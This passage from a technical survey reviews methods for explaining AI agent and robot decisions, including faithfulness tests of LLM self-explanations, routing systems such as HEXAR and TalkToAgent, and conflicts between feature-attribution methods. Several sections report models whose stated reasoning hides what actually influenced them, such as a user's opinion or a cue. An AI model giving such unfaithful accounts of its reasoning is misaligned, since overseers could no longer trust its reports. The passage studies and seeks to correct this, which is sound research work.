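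More recently, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found much higher validity in large models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on deciding whether a film review was positive and on deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Each model edited the text to reverse its own answer, then classified the edited text. The table gives averages over three ways of prompting. A closeness of 1 means the text did not change.

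| Task | Family | Valid, smallest → largest model | Closeness, smallest → largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% → 89% | 0.70 → 0.89 |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% → 87% | 0.72 → 0.85 |
| Does it follow? | Llama 3 | 20% → 88% | 0.75 → 0.78 |
| Does it follow? | Qwen 2.5 | 51% → 94% | 0.73 → 0.76 |

Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to validity. However, closeness differs from minimality as the 2025 study defines it, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have worked. Making a negative film review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging" is also easier than finding the exact age at which a model's answer changes.

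Prompting the models to first list the words behind their answer usually made their edits smaller and increased the overlap with words that people had marked as important. It did not consistently improve validity, so the explanations could look better without being more faithful.

### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

An explanation can also be useful without giving an exact threshold. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others to predict its answer in a similar case. They asked 18 models about matters such as heart disease, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five other LLMs then predicted each model's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation. The score was

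(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% would score 25%, because it removes a quarter of the errors.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is good evidence against the idea that any capable LLM could explain a model's answer as well as the model itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that many tests of this kind use artificial inputs, to which LLMs may react oddly. In this study, most of the related questions came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features.

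Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones on counterfactuals. A model's explanation may correctly identify age as a factor even if the model cannot give the age at which its answer would change. Likewise, the delivery robot's explanation might be right that its battery mattered but wrong that 36% would have been enough.

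### Training models to name what influenced them

If reruns can show whether an explanation is faithful, their results can also be used to train the model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or a hint into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. For example, adding "secretly" to "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's view of Jordan's motive. They reward the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion changed the answer, and for leaving it out if the answer stayed the same.

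They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and measured the correlation between what influenced the answers and what the explanations mentioned. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it rose from near zero to 0.66 and 0.61. The paper also reports 0.66 and 0.61 for hints after a different kind of training, which only taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had affected them, so one pair may be a copying error.

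The improvement carried over well to new sets of questions, where the correlation reached 0.69, but poorly between the two kinds of insertion. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints, while Qwen did not improve on them. Neither model improved on inserted words after training on hints.

Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge that they determined which insertions were influential only before training, although training can change a model's answers. Part of the gain may therefore come from answers that moved towards the old labels.

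In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward the reasoning a model writes before it answers if that reasoning lets a second LLM predict the model's answer to an altered question. Some original questions contain a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that the altered version leaves out. If the reasoning hides the cue's influence, the model rewrites the reasoning and trains on the new version.

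After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote in one case that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second LLM detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. A measure that combines detection and false alarms improved by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Prompts that asked for faithful reasoning helped much less. With Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points.

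Predictions improved by only about 2 points for more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different entity. On two of the four sets, even that improvement came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning.

The gains on cues carried over to new cues and to new sets of questions, where a smaller model improved by 28 to 47 points, but not to general changes. The gains also depended on the direction of the cue. With Qwen3-235B, the combined measure rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

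This last result could matter for the delivery robot because the note about Tuesday is a reason against going on, and training on cues that favour an answer might not teach the robot to mention it. Hase and Potts did not test agents that call tools, so an engineer would have to check this by rerunning the trained robot with and without the note.

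## Choosing which explainer answers a question

An engineer who has built several explainers still has to decide which one answers a given question. A component called a selector can make this decision each time someone asks. A lot depends on it, as the delivery robot's possible answers in Case B show:

| Question | Technique | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Template | "The door was closed." |
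| What mattered most? | Feature importance | "Compared with an average trip, the closed door contributed most to my return." |
| Why didn't you go on? | Search for changed circumstances | "The door was closed, and I didn't have enough charge for the distance. Either would have made me return." |
| What if the door had been open? | Rerun of the policy | "I would still have returned, because my margin was only 12%." |
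| What if you had gone on anyway? | Simulation of the other action | "I would have stopped at the closed door." |

All five answers are true, but only the third and fourth would stop someone from opening the door and waiting for the robot to come back. The wording of a question also doesn't reliably indicate which technique to use. Two of these questions begin with "What if", but one is about different circumstances and the other is about a different action. Almost any of the techniques could answer "Why did you turn back?"

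Researchers have drawn up similar tables for machine-learning models. *Questioning the AI* (2020) identified which questions each available technique could answer, and so added two kinds of question to the usual "why", "why not" and "what if". "How to be that" asks what would have to change for a different result, and "how to still be this" asks how much could change without affecting the result. In Case A, the delivery robot could answer them with "At 36% charge, I would have gone on" and "With any charge up to 34%, I would still have returned."

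*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) gives designers a guide that matches such questions to techniques and software. The paper presents the guide as only a suggestion. It covers models that give people predictions or recommendations but take no actions of their own, so asking them "What if you had gone on anyway?" would make no sense.

A designer can use a guide like this, but it would not work well for users. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that users cannot reliably match their question to a technique because they would have to know what each technique does. The system can't detect a wrong choice either, since the user makes it before the system receives anything.

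Designers who start from the available techniques also leave out questions that none of those techniques answers. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 participants videos and short reports of robots doing housework, and collected 1,893 questions the participants would want to ask. The largest of the twelve categories, with 21.4% of the questions, was about details of how the robot carried out the task. On average, participants rated why-questions second-lowest in importance. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle hypothetical situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct.

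Most scenes showed robots succeeding at their jobs, so participants had less reason to ask "why" than someone whose parcel has just been carried away. Even so, a selector will receive many questions that need only a search of the event log, such as "Which rooms did you clean?"

### HEXAR: routing by module

A selector can choose an explainer by the part of the system involved or by the kind of question. HEXAR, the home-assistance system that Love and colleagues presented in January 2026, mostly goes by the part of the system. The robot has five modules, each with a different explainer:

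| Module | Explainer | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Task planner | LLM that reads the user's request, the plan, any planning errors and the status of each skill | 4 |
| Navigation | LLM that reads filtered navigation logs and a list of example faults | 6 |
| Asking a person for help | Causal model that yields counterfactuals, which an LLM rewords | 8 |
| Speech | Template for a timeout | 1 |
| Pizza recommender | LIME, which finds the most relevant ingredient | 1 |

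Asking for help is the most complicated skill. The robot has to detect a person, approach them, make its request and confirm that they have helped. If one of these steps fails, the causal model identifies a change that would have made that step succeed. If nothing failed, the program checks for known problems, such as an uncertain estimate of where the person was standing, and fills in a template.

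The selector first checks the robot's latest plan. If a skill in the plan failed, it calls the explainer for that skill, and if the plan itself was invalid, it calls the planner's explainer. Otherwise, an LLM picks the explainer that best fits the user's question. Only one explainer answers each question, so the system doesn't need to merge explanations.

Love and colleagues tested the system in 20 scenarios on a real robot in a studio apartment. They caused problems by changing settings, putting obstacles in the robot's way or inserting faulty plans. Each scenario had three versions of the user's task, which gave 60 recordings. They asked three questions about each recording, from a vague "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?" This gave 180 explanations for each method.

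The evaluation compared HEXAR with two alternatives that had access to the same information. One ran all five explainers and told an LLM to merge the results and keep only what was relevant. The other gave all the logs and settings to a single LLM.

| | HEXAR | All explainers, merged | Single LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
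| Accurate (true cause, nothing false) | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 10.1 s | 7.9 s |

The two alternatives were about equally accurate, but the single LLM often missed the cause, while the merged version usually found it and then added something false. In one scenario, the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous driving. HEXAR gave this reason. The merged version gave it too, but incorrectly added that the plan was wrong because it left out the trip to the kitchen.

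In most of the merged version's errors, the planner's explainer reported problems that didn't exist, and the merging LLM included them alongside the true cause. This probably happened because "Why didn't you bring it?" implies that something went wrong, and the planner's explainer can attribute the failure to little except the plan. HEXAR avoids these errors by calling that explainer only when the plan seems to be at fault. Another remedy would be to let every explainer reply that it found no problem in its module.

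### How far the HEXAR result goes

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer for 179 of 180 questions, but not every choice depended on the question. Judging by their descriptions, about 13 of the 20 scenarios involved a failed skill or an invalid plan, which determines the explainer automatically. The LLM would have made the choice for only the remaining 63 or so questions. One error in 63 is still a very good result, though it comes from only about seven scenarios.

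The error occurred when the robot had to deliver a book to the living room, but its plan left out the trip there. For the question "Why didn't you go to the living room?", the LLM chose the navigation explainer, presumably because the question was about going somewhere. That explainer replied that it did not have enough information. The planner's explainer was the right choice because the robot had never tried to go.

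Giving priority to failures can also make the selector explain a failure the user did not ask about. Suppose the robot recommends a mushroom pizza, and its speech then times out. If the user asks, "Why mushrooms?", the selector finds the failed speech skill and calls the speech explainer, which explains the timeout. The experiment could not reveal this weakness because every question concerned the problem under test. To prevent this error, the selector could have the LLM check whether the question concerns the failure before giving the failure priority.

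The opposite problem arises when a module fails without reporting it, as when the delivery robot's camera mistakes an open door for a closed one. Every module's status is normal, so a selector like HEXAR's would probably send "Why did you turn back?" to the explainer for the decision rule. If the listener replied, "But the door is open", the selector could call the camera's explainer, but only if it recognised the reply as a question about the camera.

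The size of HEXAR's advantage also depends on the LLM. Love and colleagues used phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, wherever the system needed an LLM, to show that everything could run on a consumer graphics card. A current frontier model reading all the logs alone would probably do much better than 66%. It would also improve some of HEXAR's explainers, but they have less room to improve. HEXAR's speed advantage is more likely to last, because running one explainer takes less computation than running five or processing every log.

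In the results for individual modules, the single LLM was competitive with HEXAR on navigation and planning, where HEXAR also uses an LLM, and on the simple explanations for speech and pizza. It had difficulty with requests for help, which HEXAR explains with a causal model. So at least part of HEXAR's advantage comes from a better technique for one complicated skill, rather than from the selector.

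The experiment is weak evidence about templates and feature importance, because each was tested in only one scenario, with nine explanations. The nine explanations for each scenario share the same cause, so the full set of 180 is less varied than its size suggests. The researchers who built the explainers also chose the test problems, although they based them on categories from an earlier user study, so the test doesn't show how HEXAR would handle a problem that nobody had expected.

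Three of the co-authors judged the explanations independently, without being told which method had produced each one, and disagreed on only about 1% of the labels. This makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, although they may have recognised the merged explanations by their style. Love and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped users.

### TalkToAgent: routing by the kind of question

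Routing by module is no use when a single neural network makes all the decisions. TalkToAgent, the system that Kim and colleagues built for an agent controlling four water tanks, goes by the kind of question instead. It gives LLMs five roles:

- The coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool.
- The explainer puts the tool's results into words.
- The coder writes any new program that the tool needs.
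- The evaluator checks whether that program does what the user asked.
- The debugger suggests how to fix it if it doesn't.

The tools are ordinary programs. One computes Shapley-based scores for questions about what mattered most. Another forecasts rewards by type and over time for questions about what the agent is trying to achieve. The remaining tools produce three kinds of counterfactual by simulating what would happen if the agent acted differently.

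An action-based counterfactual fixes an action for a period, for example by setting a pump to 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. The agent therefore can't correct the change at the next step, as it could if the action were forced for only one step.

A behaviour-based counterfactual handles requests that contain no numbers, such as "Why don't you act more cautiously?" The coordinator turns the adjective into a smoothing factor α, and a program calculates a new series of actions:

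a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁).

Here aₜ is the agent's original action at step t, and a′ₜ is the new one. With α = 1, the two are equal. If α is between 0 and 1, the new actions follow the old ones slowly, which suits words like "cautious" or "calm". If α is above 1, they overshoot the old ones, which suits "aggressive".

For "opposite" behaviour, α would have to be negative, and the values could then grow without limit. The program therefore uses a different formula,

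a′ₜ = a₀ + α(aₜ − a₀),

which reflects the actions around their starting value. Suppose the agent raises a pump from 4 to 6 volts and keeps it there:

| Step | Original | Cautious, α = 0.3 | Aggressive, α = 1.5 | Opposite, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 4.6 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.02 | 5.5 | 2 |

The first formula can also diverge when α is above 2, because each correction then overshoots by more than the last. An engineer should therefore limit the values the LLM may choose.

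A policy-based counterfactual temporarily replaces the whole policy, for example with a controller that only switches the pumps between high and low. The coder has up to ten attempts to write the new policy correctly. In a test with ten such requests, adding the debugger reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same error.

The delivery robot would need this last kind of counterfactual to answer "What if you had been bolder?" Its two actions have no values in between, so there is nothing to smooth, but the coder could lower the rule's reserve from 15% to 10%. In Case A, the 12% margin would then be enough, and the robot would go on.

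### Routing accuracy on 90 questions

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions, with 10 for policy-based counterfactuals and 20 for each of the other four types. They ran every test ten times, with and without labelled examples in the prompt:

| Model | Correct with examples | Correct without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
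| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

These models are all old by now, but even the smallest chose correctly more than four times out of five when given only descriptions of the tools. GPT-4.1 also supplied the right settings every time, including suitable values of α. Most of the errors were on behaviour-based questions, such as a request to "keep the same action". Another counterfactual tool could also have handled that request, so some of these mistakes would have done little harm.

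This test was probably easier than real use, because the researchers wrote the questions and each one matched one of the tools. A question such as "Why did the water go down before it went up?" could reasonably go to several of them. HEXAR's 99.4% is not comparable with these figures, because its selector chose among modules and could often use a recorded failure to make the choice.

Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee the right text either. In one example, a user asks whether opposite control would have prevented the water in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues report that it immediately relieved the problem in tank 1 but made it worse in tank 2. But in the full sample answer, the LLM wrote that opposite control amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. Both accounts support the conclusion that the agent's own control was better, but the LLM's answer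 is wrong about tank 1, which the user had asked about.

### Using both kinds of routing

A robot with many modules can use both methods, first choosing the module and then the explanation technique. HEXAR's general design allows this because its selector can choose among a module's explainers based on the type of user or question. Love and colleagues gave each module only one explainer, so they did not test this.

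For the delivery robot, the two steps might work like this:

| Question | Module | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you turn back? | Decision rule | Template |
| What if the door had been open? | Decision rule | Rerun of the policy |
| Why did you think the door was closed? | Camera | Saliency map, put into words |
| Why did you stop for ten seconds on the way back? | Wheels | Search of the log |

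Choosing the right module matters most for the question about the camera. The decision rule receives only the word "closed", so no technique applied to the rule could explain why the camera reported it. The first two questions concern the same module, so the choice of technique matters more for them. If the template were used to answer "What if the door had been open?", the person would hear again that the door was closed.

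The *X-SYS* architecture (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) handles several practical tasks that HEXAR's selector does not. It puts a coordinating layer between the user's screen and the programs that compute explanations. This layer routes requests, checks access permissions, keeps an audit log and stores results for reuse. It can also run quick explanations while the user waits and slow ones in the background. Labarta and colleagues aim for responses within about one second, so that users don't lose their train of thought. HEXAR took 1.7 seconds on average.

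The architecture is part of a tool for examining models that process images and text, not a robot, but a robot's selector has similar requirements. Suppose an engineer lowered the delivery robot's reserve from 15% to 10% on Monday, and someone asks about a trip on the previous Friday. The selector has to use Friday's version of the rule, or a rerun of Case A will show the robot going on. Similarly, if the selector looks up stored answers only by the wording of the question, everyone who asks "Why did you turn back?" will get the explanation for the first person's parcel.

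### Choosing records for a single explainer

A selector can also choose which records to give a single LLM, which then writes the answer. *RACCOON* (Bustamante Gomez, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a wheelchair with a robotic arm. For example, a user might ask the robot whether it can locate the microwave. An LLM given the camera image may answer yes even though the robot's object detector has missed the microwave and the arm therefore can't use it. RACCOON's selector sends the question to the module that stores detected objects. That module returns a short text listing a mug, a thermos and a drawer, and the LLM answers that the robot cannot locate a microwave.

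*Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*, an earlier version of the work by Bustamante, Knauer and colleagues, trained the selector on 322 example questions. Eight of the ten categories corresponded to modules, and the other two were for toxic questions and for unknown or deceptive ones. A program converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a classifier then predicted the category. The two most similar example questions could contribute up to two more categories. This allowed for questions such as "What graspable objects do you locate now?", which concern both the detected objects and the robot's abilities.

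The chosen categories included the correct one 93.5% of the time, but only 62.7% of the chosen categories were correct. That is a reasonable compromise here, because leaving the LLM without the information it needs to answer is worse than making the prompt longer with an unnecessary summary.

On 63 questions about objects and possible tasks, 92.1% of RACCOON's answers agreed with the robot's internal records, compared with 31.7% for a model given only the camera images. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the image model had no access to those records, but it shows that an accurate description of the room may not match them. One author judged all the answers, and Bustamante and colleagues call the result preliminary.

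Giving the LLM the summaries from every category raised the average time to answer from 4.0 to 9.4 seconds and made the answers less truthful in a test with 12 questions. This agrees with the HEXAR result that irrelevant material introduces errors. But the LLM was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, so a current model might handle the extra text much better.

### Explainers that call one another

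A failure in one module can be caused by another. Suppose a robot fails to hand someone a cup because its gripper never closed. The module for interacting with people reports the failure, so the selector will call that module's explainer, which on its own can report only that the handover didn't happen. HEXAR's design would allow that explainer to call the gripper's explainer and include the result in its answer. Love and colleagues give a handover as an example, but leave explainers that call one another for future work.

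Letting one explainer call another should be fairly easy to add, because every explainer accepts the same form of call. The interaction explainer would pass on a new question, "Why didn't the gripper close?", with a narrower time window. An engineer should limit the number of successive calls, since two explainers that each trace the cause to the other's module could otherwise call each other forever. Recording the whole chain would also help a technician see which explainer supplied the cause.

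Smart homes have the same problem on a larger scale, because their devices come from different manufacturers and nobody designed them as a single system. In *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues (2022) point out that users still expect one coherent explanation, as if a single agent had made all the decisions. In their design, each local explainer covers one part of the home, and a central component called Spotlight combines the partial explanations.

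Suppose someone asks why the bedroom is cold. The heating system's explainer can report that the radiator is off, but not why. If the radiator switches off whenever a window is open, Spotlight also needs the window sensor's explainer to complete the answer.

This only works if the local explainers share a vocabulary. In *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes*, Houze, Diaconescu and colleagues (2022) have each one translate its device's readings into common statements and events. A thermometer's explainer might turn "16.2" into "the room is cold", which Spotlight can use without any information about thermometers. The translation has to account for context, since what counts as cold depends on the month. Local explainers can also join or leave the system as people add or remove devices, so Spotlight doesn't need a predefined list of devices.

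Houze and colleagues demonstrated the design on a physical model of a house with real sensors, and few projects have gone much further. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found only 24 that fitted their definition of a system that can explain its own behaviour while running. Many of those 24 were mainly conceptual. Their definition excludes methods based on LIME or SHAP, which they regard as producing only rankings. It would exclude HEXAR's pizza explainer unless something turned its ranking into a reason.

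An alternative is to send all information to one place, so that explainers don't have to call one another. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes this for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, and a single, separate explainer receives everything the agent and the sensors produce.

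This explainer still has to distinguish between kinds of question. For "Why did you go to C instead of B?", it checks the records and finds that there was an obstacle on the way to B. For "Why can't you go to X?", it has no record to check because the robot hasn't tried. It therefore has the agent evaluate an instruction to go to X without carrying it out, and might find that X is too close to a drum of waste. The agent would probably need to be modified to allow this. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

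### When no explainer fits

The selector needs to be able to choose none of the explainers, because a selector that always picks the closest match will sometimes call an explainer that has no relevant information. If that explainer is a template, its answer will be obviously irrelevant. An LLM is more dangerous because, as Wachowiak and colleagues warn, it may make up an answer if it lacks the necessary records.

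TalkToAgent's coordinator returns an error if a request is outside the scope of its tools, and its coder does the same if asked for a type of controller it isn't supposed to write. RACCOON's category for unknown and deceptive questions serves a similar purpose. Such a category needs training examples that include sensible questions the robot can't answer, because a system trained only on obvious nonsense may miss them. All 90 of TalkToAgent's test questions were in scope, so its routing scores don't measure how often the coordinator would reject out-of-scope requests.

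An explainer's reply can also show that the selector chose the wrong explainer. In HEXAR's one routing error, the navigation explainer replied that it lacked the information, and the selector passed this reply to the user. The selector could instead have tried the planner's explainer, which had the plan with the missing step. This would have added a second or two. It wouldn't have helped if the first explainer had invented an answer, so prompts for LLM explainers should make it easy for them to decline.

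"I can't answer that" is a safe reply but not a very useful one. Often the selector can determine what the obstacle is and tell the user:

| Question to the delivery robot | Obstacle | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you take the lift? | It didn't | "I didn't take the lift. I turned back at the door." |
| Why didn't you phone me? | It has no such action | "I can't make calls. I can only go on or return to charge." |
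| Why did you turn back last month? | The log no longer covers that date | "My records only go back to last Tuesday." |
| Why is the door closed? | It has no information about the cause | "I can see that it's closed, but I don't know why." |

The first question is the riskiest because it assumes a journey that never took place. A selector that classifies questions only by type will pass it on as a why-question, and an LLM may then supply a plausible reason for the journey. Checking the event log for the action before calling any explainer prevents this.

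## Joining explanations that say different things

When a selector calls only one explainer, the listener never has to reconcile two answers. But an accident investigator may want every explanation available, and a follow-up question may go to a different technique from the first. In Case B, where the delivery robot faces a closed door and also has too little charge for the distance, three techniques give these answers:

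| Technique | Answer |
|---|---|
| Template | The door was closed. |
| Shapley scores for the decision, against an average trip | Door −2/3, battery −1/6, distance −1/6 |
| Counterfactual search | The robot would have gone on if the door had been open and it had also had at least 36% charge or at most 34 metres to go. |

All three are true, but only the counterfactual would prepare a listener for the robot leaving even after someone opens the door.

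### Different questions, partial answers and contradictions

Some explanations differ because they answer different questions. In Case A, for example, the input with the largest margin score depends on which trip serves as the baseline. These explanations don't conflict, so the robot only has to name the baseline in each sentence.

Other explanations are partial answers to the same question, and a program can and usually should join them. In Case B, the closed door was sufficient to send the robot back, but opening it was not sufficient to keep the robot going. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes explanations based on sufficiency and those based on necessity as often incomplete but complementary.

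When two statements really contradict each other, no wording can make both true. An example is an LLM's false claim that the robot in Case B would have gone on with the door open. If a rerun shows that a claim like this is false, the program should discard it instead of trying to reconcile it with the other statement.

### A joined sentence for Case B

The robot could combine its three answers like this:

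"I turned back because the door was closed. Opening it wouldn't have been enough, because I also had too little charge for the distance. I would have needed at least 36%, or a trip of 34 metres or less."

The combined explanation takes the check that ended the computation from the template, and everything about what would have changed the decision from the counterfactual. It uses the feature-importance scores only to order the causes.

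They get this minor role because the same scores can describe opposite situations. In Case A, the battery and the distance score −1/2 each, and changing either one would have kept the robot going. In Case B, if the program treats battery and distance as one input, that input and the door also score −1/2 each, but both have to change. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives a similar pair of examples and defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change, but not when any are left out. Case A has two such sets, {battery} and {distance}, and Case B has {door, battery} and {door, distance}.

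Scoring a total instead of the decision adds another problem, because the top input may not affect the decision at all. In another of their examples, a system approves a case if

A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ ≥ 1,

where each input is 0 or 1. When all three are 1, the total is 22, and A₃ has the highest Shapley value for it, 10 against 6 for each of the others. Yet A₃ never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the total reaches 1 without A₃, and if both are absent, A₃ adds nothing.

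This suggests, as a working rule, that a joined explanation should base its claims about what would have changed the outcome on the counterfactual, and use scores only to order the causes. The text then wouldn't claim that changing an input like A₃ would have changed the outcome, however high its score, but it would still include the battery in Case B, which scores only −1/6. The battery and the distance tie in Case B, but the battery reduced the margin more compared with an average trip, so the robot can mention it first.

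There is some evidence that scores are good enough for ranking inputs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) tests LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit. For 200 cases from each, a program tried to reverse the model's prediction by changing only one highly ranked input. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, this worked less than half the time for each of the top three inputs, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other 17 together almost always worked, though 17 inputs offer more possible changes than one. With one exception, changing a higher-ranked input worked more often than changing a lower-ranked one. The ranking was therefore informative, even though advice to change only the top input would usually have failed.

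Scores can also speed up the counterfactual search by setting the order in which inputs are changed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that such searches scale well to models with very many inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Shapley values with counterfactuals for learning agents, on the grounds that Shapley values are limited in explaining specific action choices and that it is hard to quantify how counterfactuals differ with existing methods.

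### When feature rankings disagree

With the delivery robot, a rerun can settle any dispute about what would have happened, but it is harder to settle which input mattered most. Mothilal and Tan describe a model with over 200 inputs that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. LIME ranked the patient's main complaints highest, SHAP ranked demographic data highest, and a ranking derived from counterfactuals put triage data first.

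Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicts between explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, but they still expected the methods to agree on the top inputs, their order and the signs of their scores.

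Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. For example, feature agreement between two explanations E₁ and E₂ is

|top(E₁, k) ∩ top(E₂, k)| / k,

the share of the k highest-scoring inputs that both have in common. The table applies all six to the delivery robot's margin scores in Case A, comparing the average trip as baseline (battery −0.28, distance −0.10, door 0) with yesterday's trip (battery −0.03, distance −0.15, door 0). The first four measures use the top two inputs, and the others use all three.

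| Measure | What must match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The input is in both top lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | The input is in both, with the same sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | The input is in both, at the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | The whole order, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | The order within each pair of inputs | 2/3 |

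The same two explanations can therefore agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure. An engineer monitoring disagreement should choose the measure that matches what the robot's sentence reports. If the sentence names only the top input, the relevant measure is feature agreement with k = 1, which is 0 here.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on models for tabular data, text and images. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases. For a news classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages a network's sensitivity over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.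 Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs, and perhaps with the model's complexity.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a simpler gradient method in only 7%. Common reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%), and that a method's explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%), which favors plausible explanations even if they aren't faithful.

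Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

### Checking whether the conflict is real

Many of these disagreements may not be contradictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same assumptions, such as the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs. They recommend four steps:

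1. Check that both methods score the same output and the same units, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in missing inputs.
3. Run each method with more samples to measure its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if none of this explains the difference.

The two rankings in the table above fail at step 2 because their baselines differ. Scores for the delivery robot's margin and scores for its decision fail at step 1. Even two programs that both compute "Shapley values" may fail, because different versions of the method give very different results for the same prediction (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*).

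Sarpong and Commey's argument shows that the methods don't contradict each other, but it doesn't help an analyst who has two rankings and doesn't know what each one measures. The analyst would need each explainer to return its baseline and the output it scored along with the text.

Even if the baseline and output match, the methods may still differ in how they treat inputs that interact or are correlated. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by splitting the possible situations into regions where the methods agree more closely. In a model of bicycle rentals, for instance, the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Describing the two types of day separately removes much of the disagreement. After up to three levels of splits, between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement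 remained, depending on the model and the methods compared.

Regions suit the delivery robot's rule, since the battery and the distance matter only when the door is open. But in Case B, the explanation for the closed-door region would be that the robot always returns when the door is closed. Every method would give this same explanation, and the listener would again hear nothing about the battery.

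*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that its explainers agree more. This might be acceptable for a new policy, but it can't explain decisions an existing robot has already made. Agreement also isn't evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can share the same mistake.

### Averaging the scores

Another response is to average the methods' scores. Rieger and Hansen proposed a plain average and a version that gives less weight to inputs on which the methods disagree. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead choose a separate set of weights for each prediction. With methods φ¹ to φᵏ, the combined scores are

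φ = ω₁φ¹ + … + ωₖφᵏ,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. To make the result more faithful, a program chooses the weights that minimise infidelity,

E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here, I is a random change to the inputs, Iᵀφ is the drop in output that the scores φ predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that actually occurs. The program can also minimise how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

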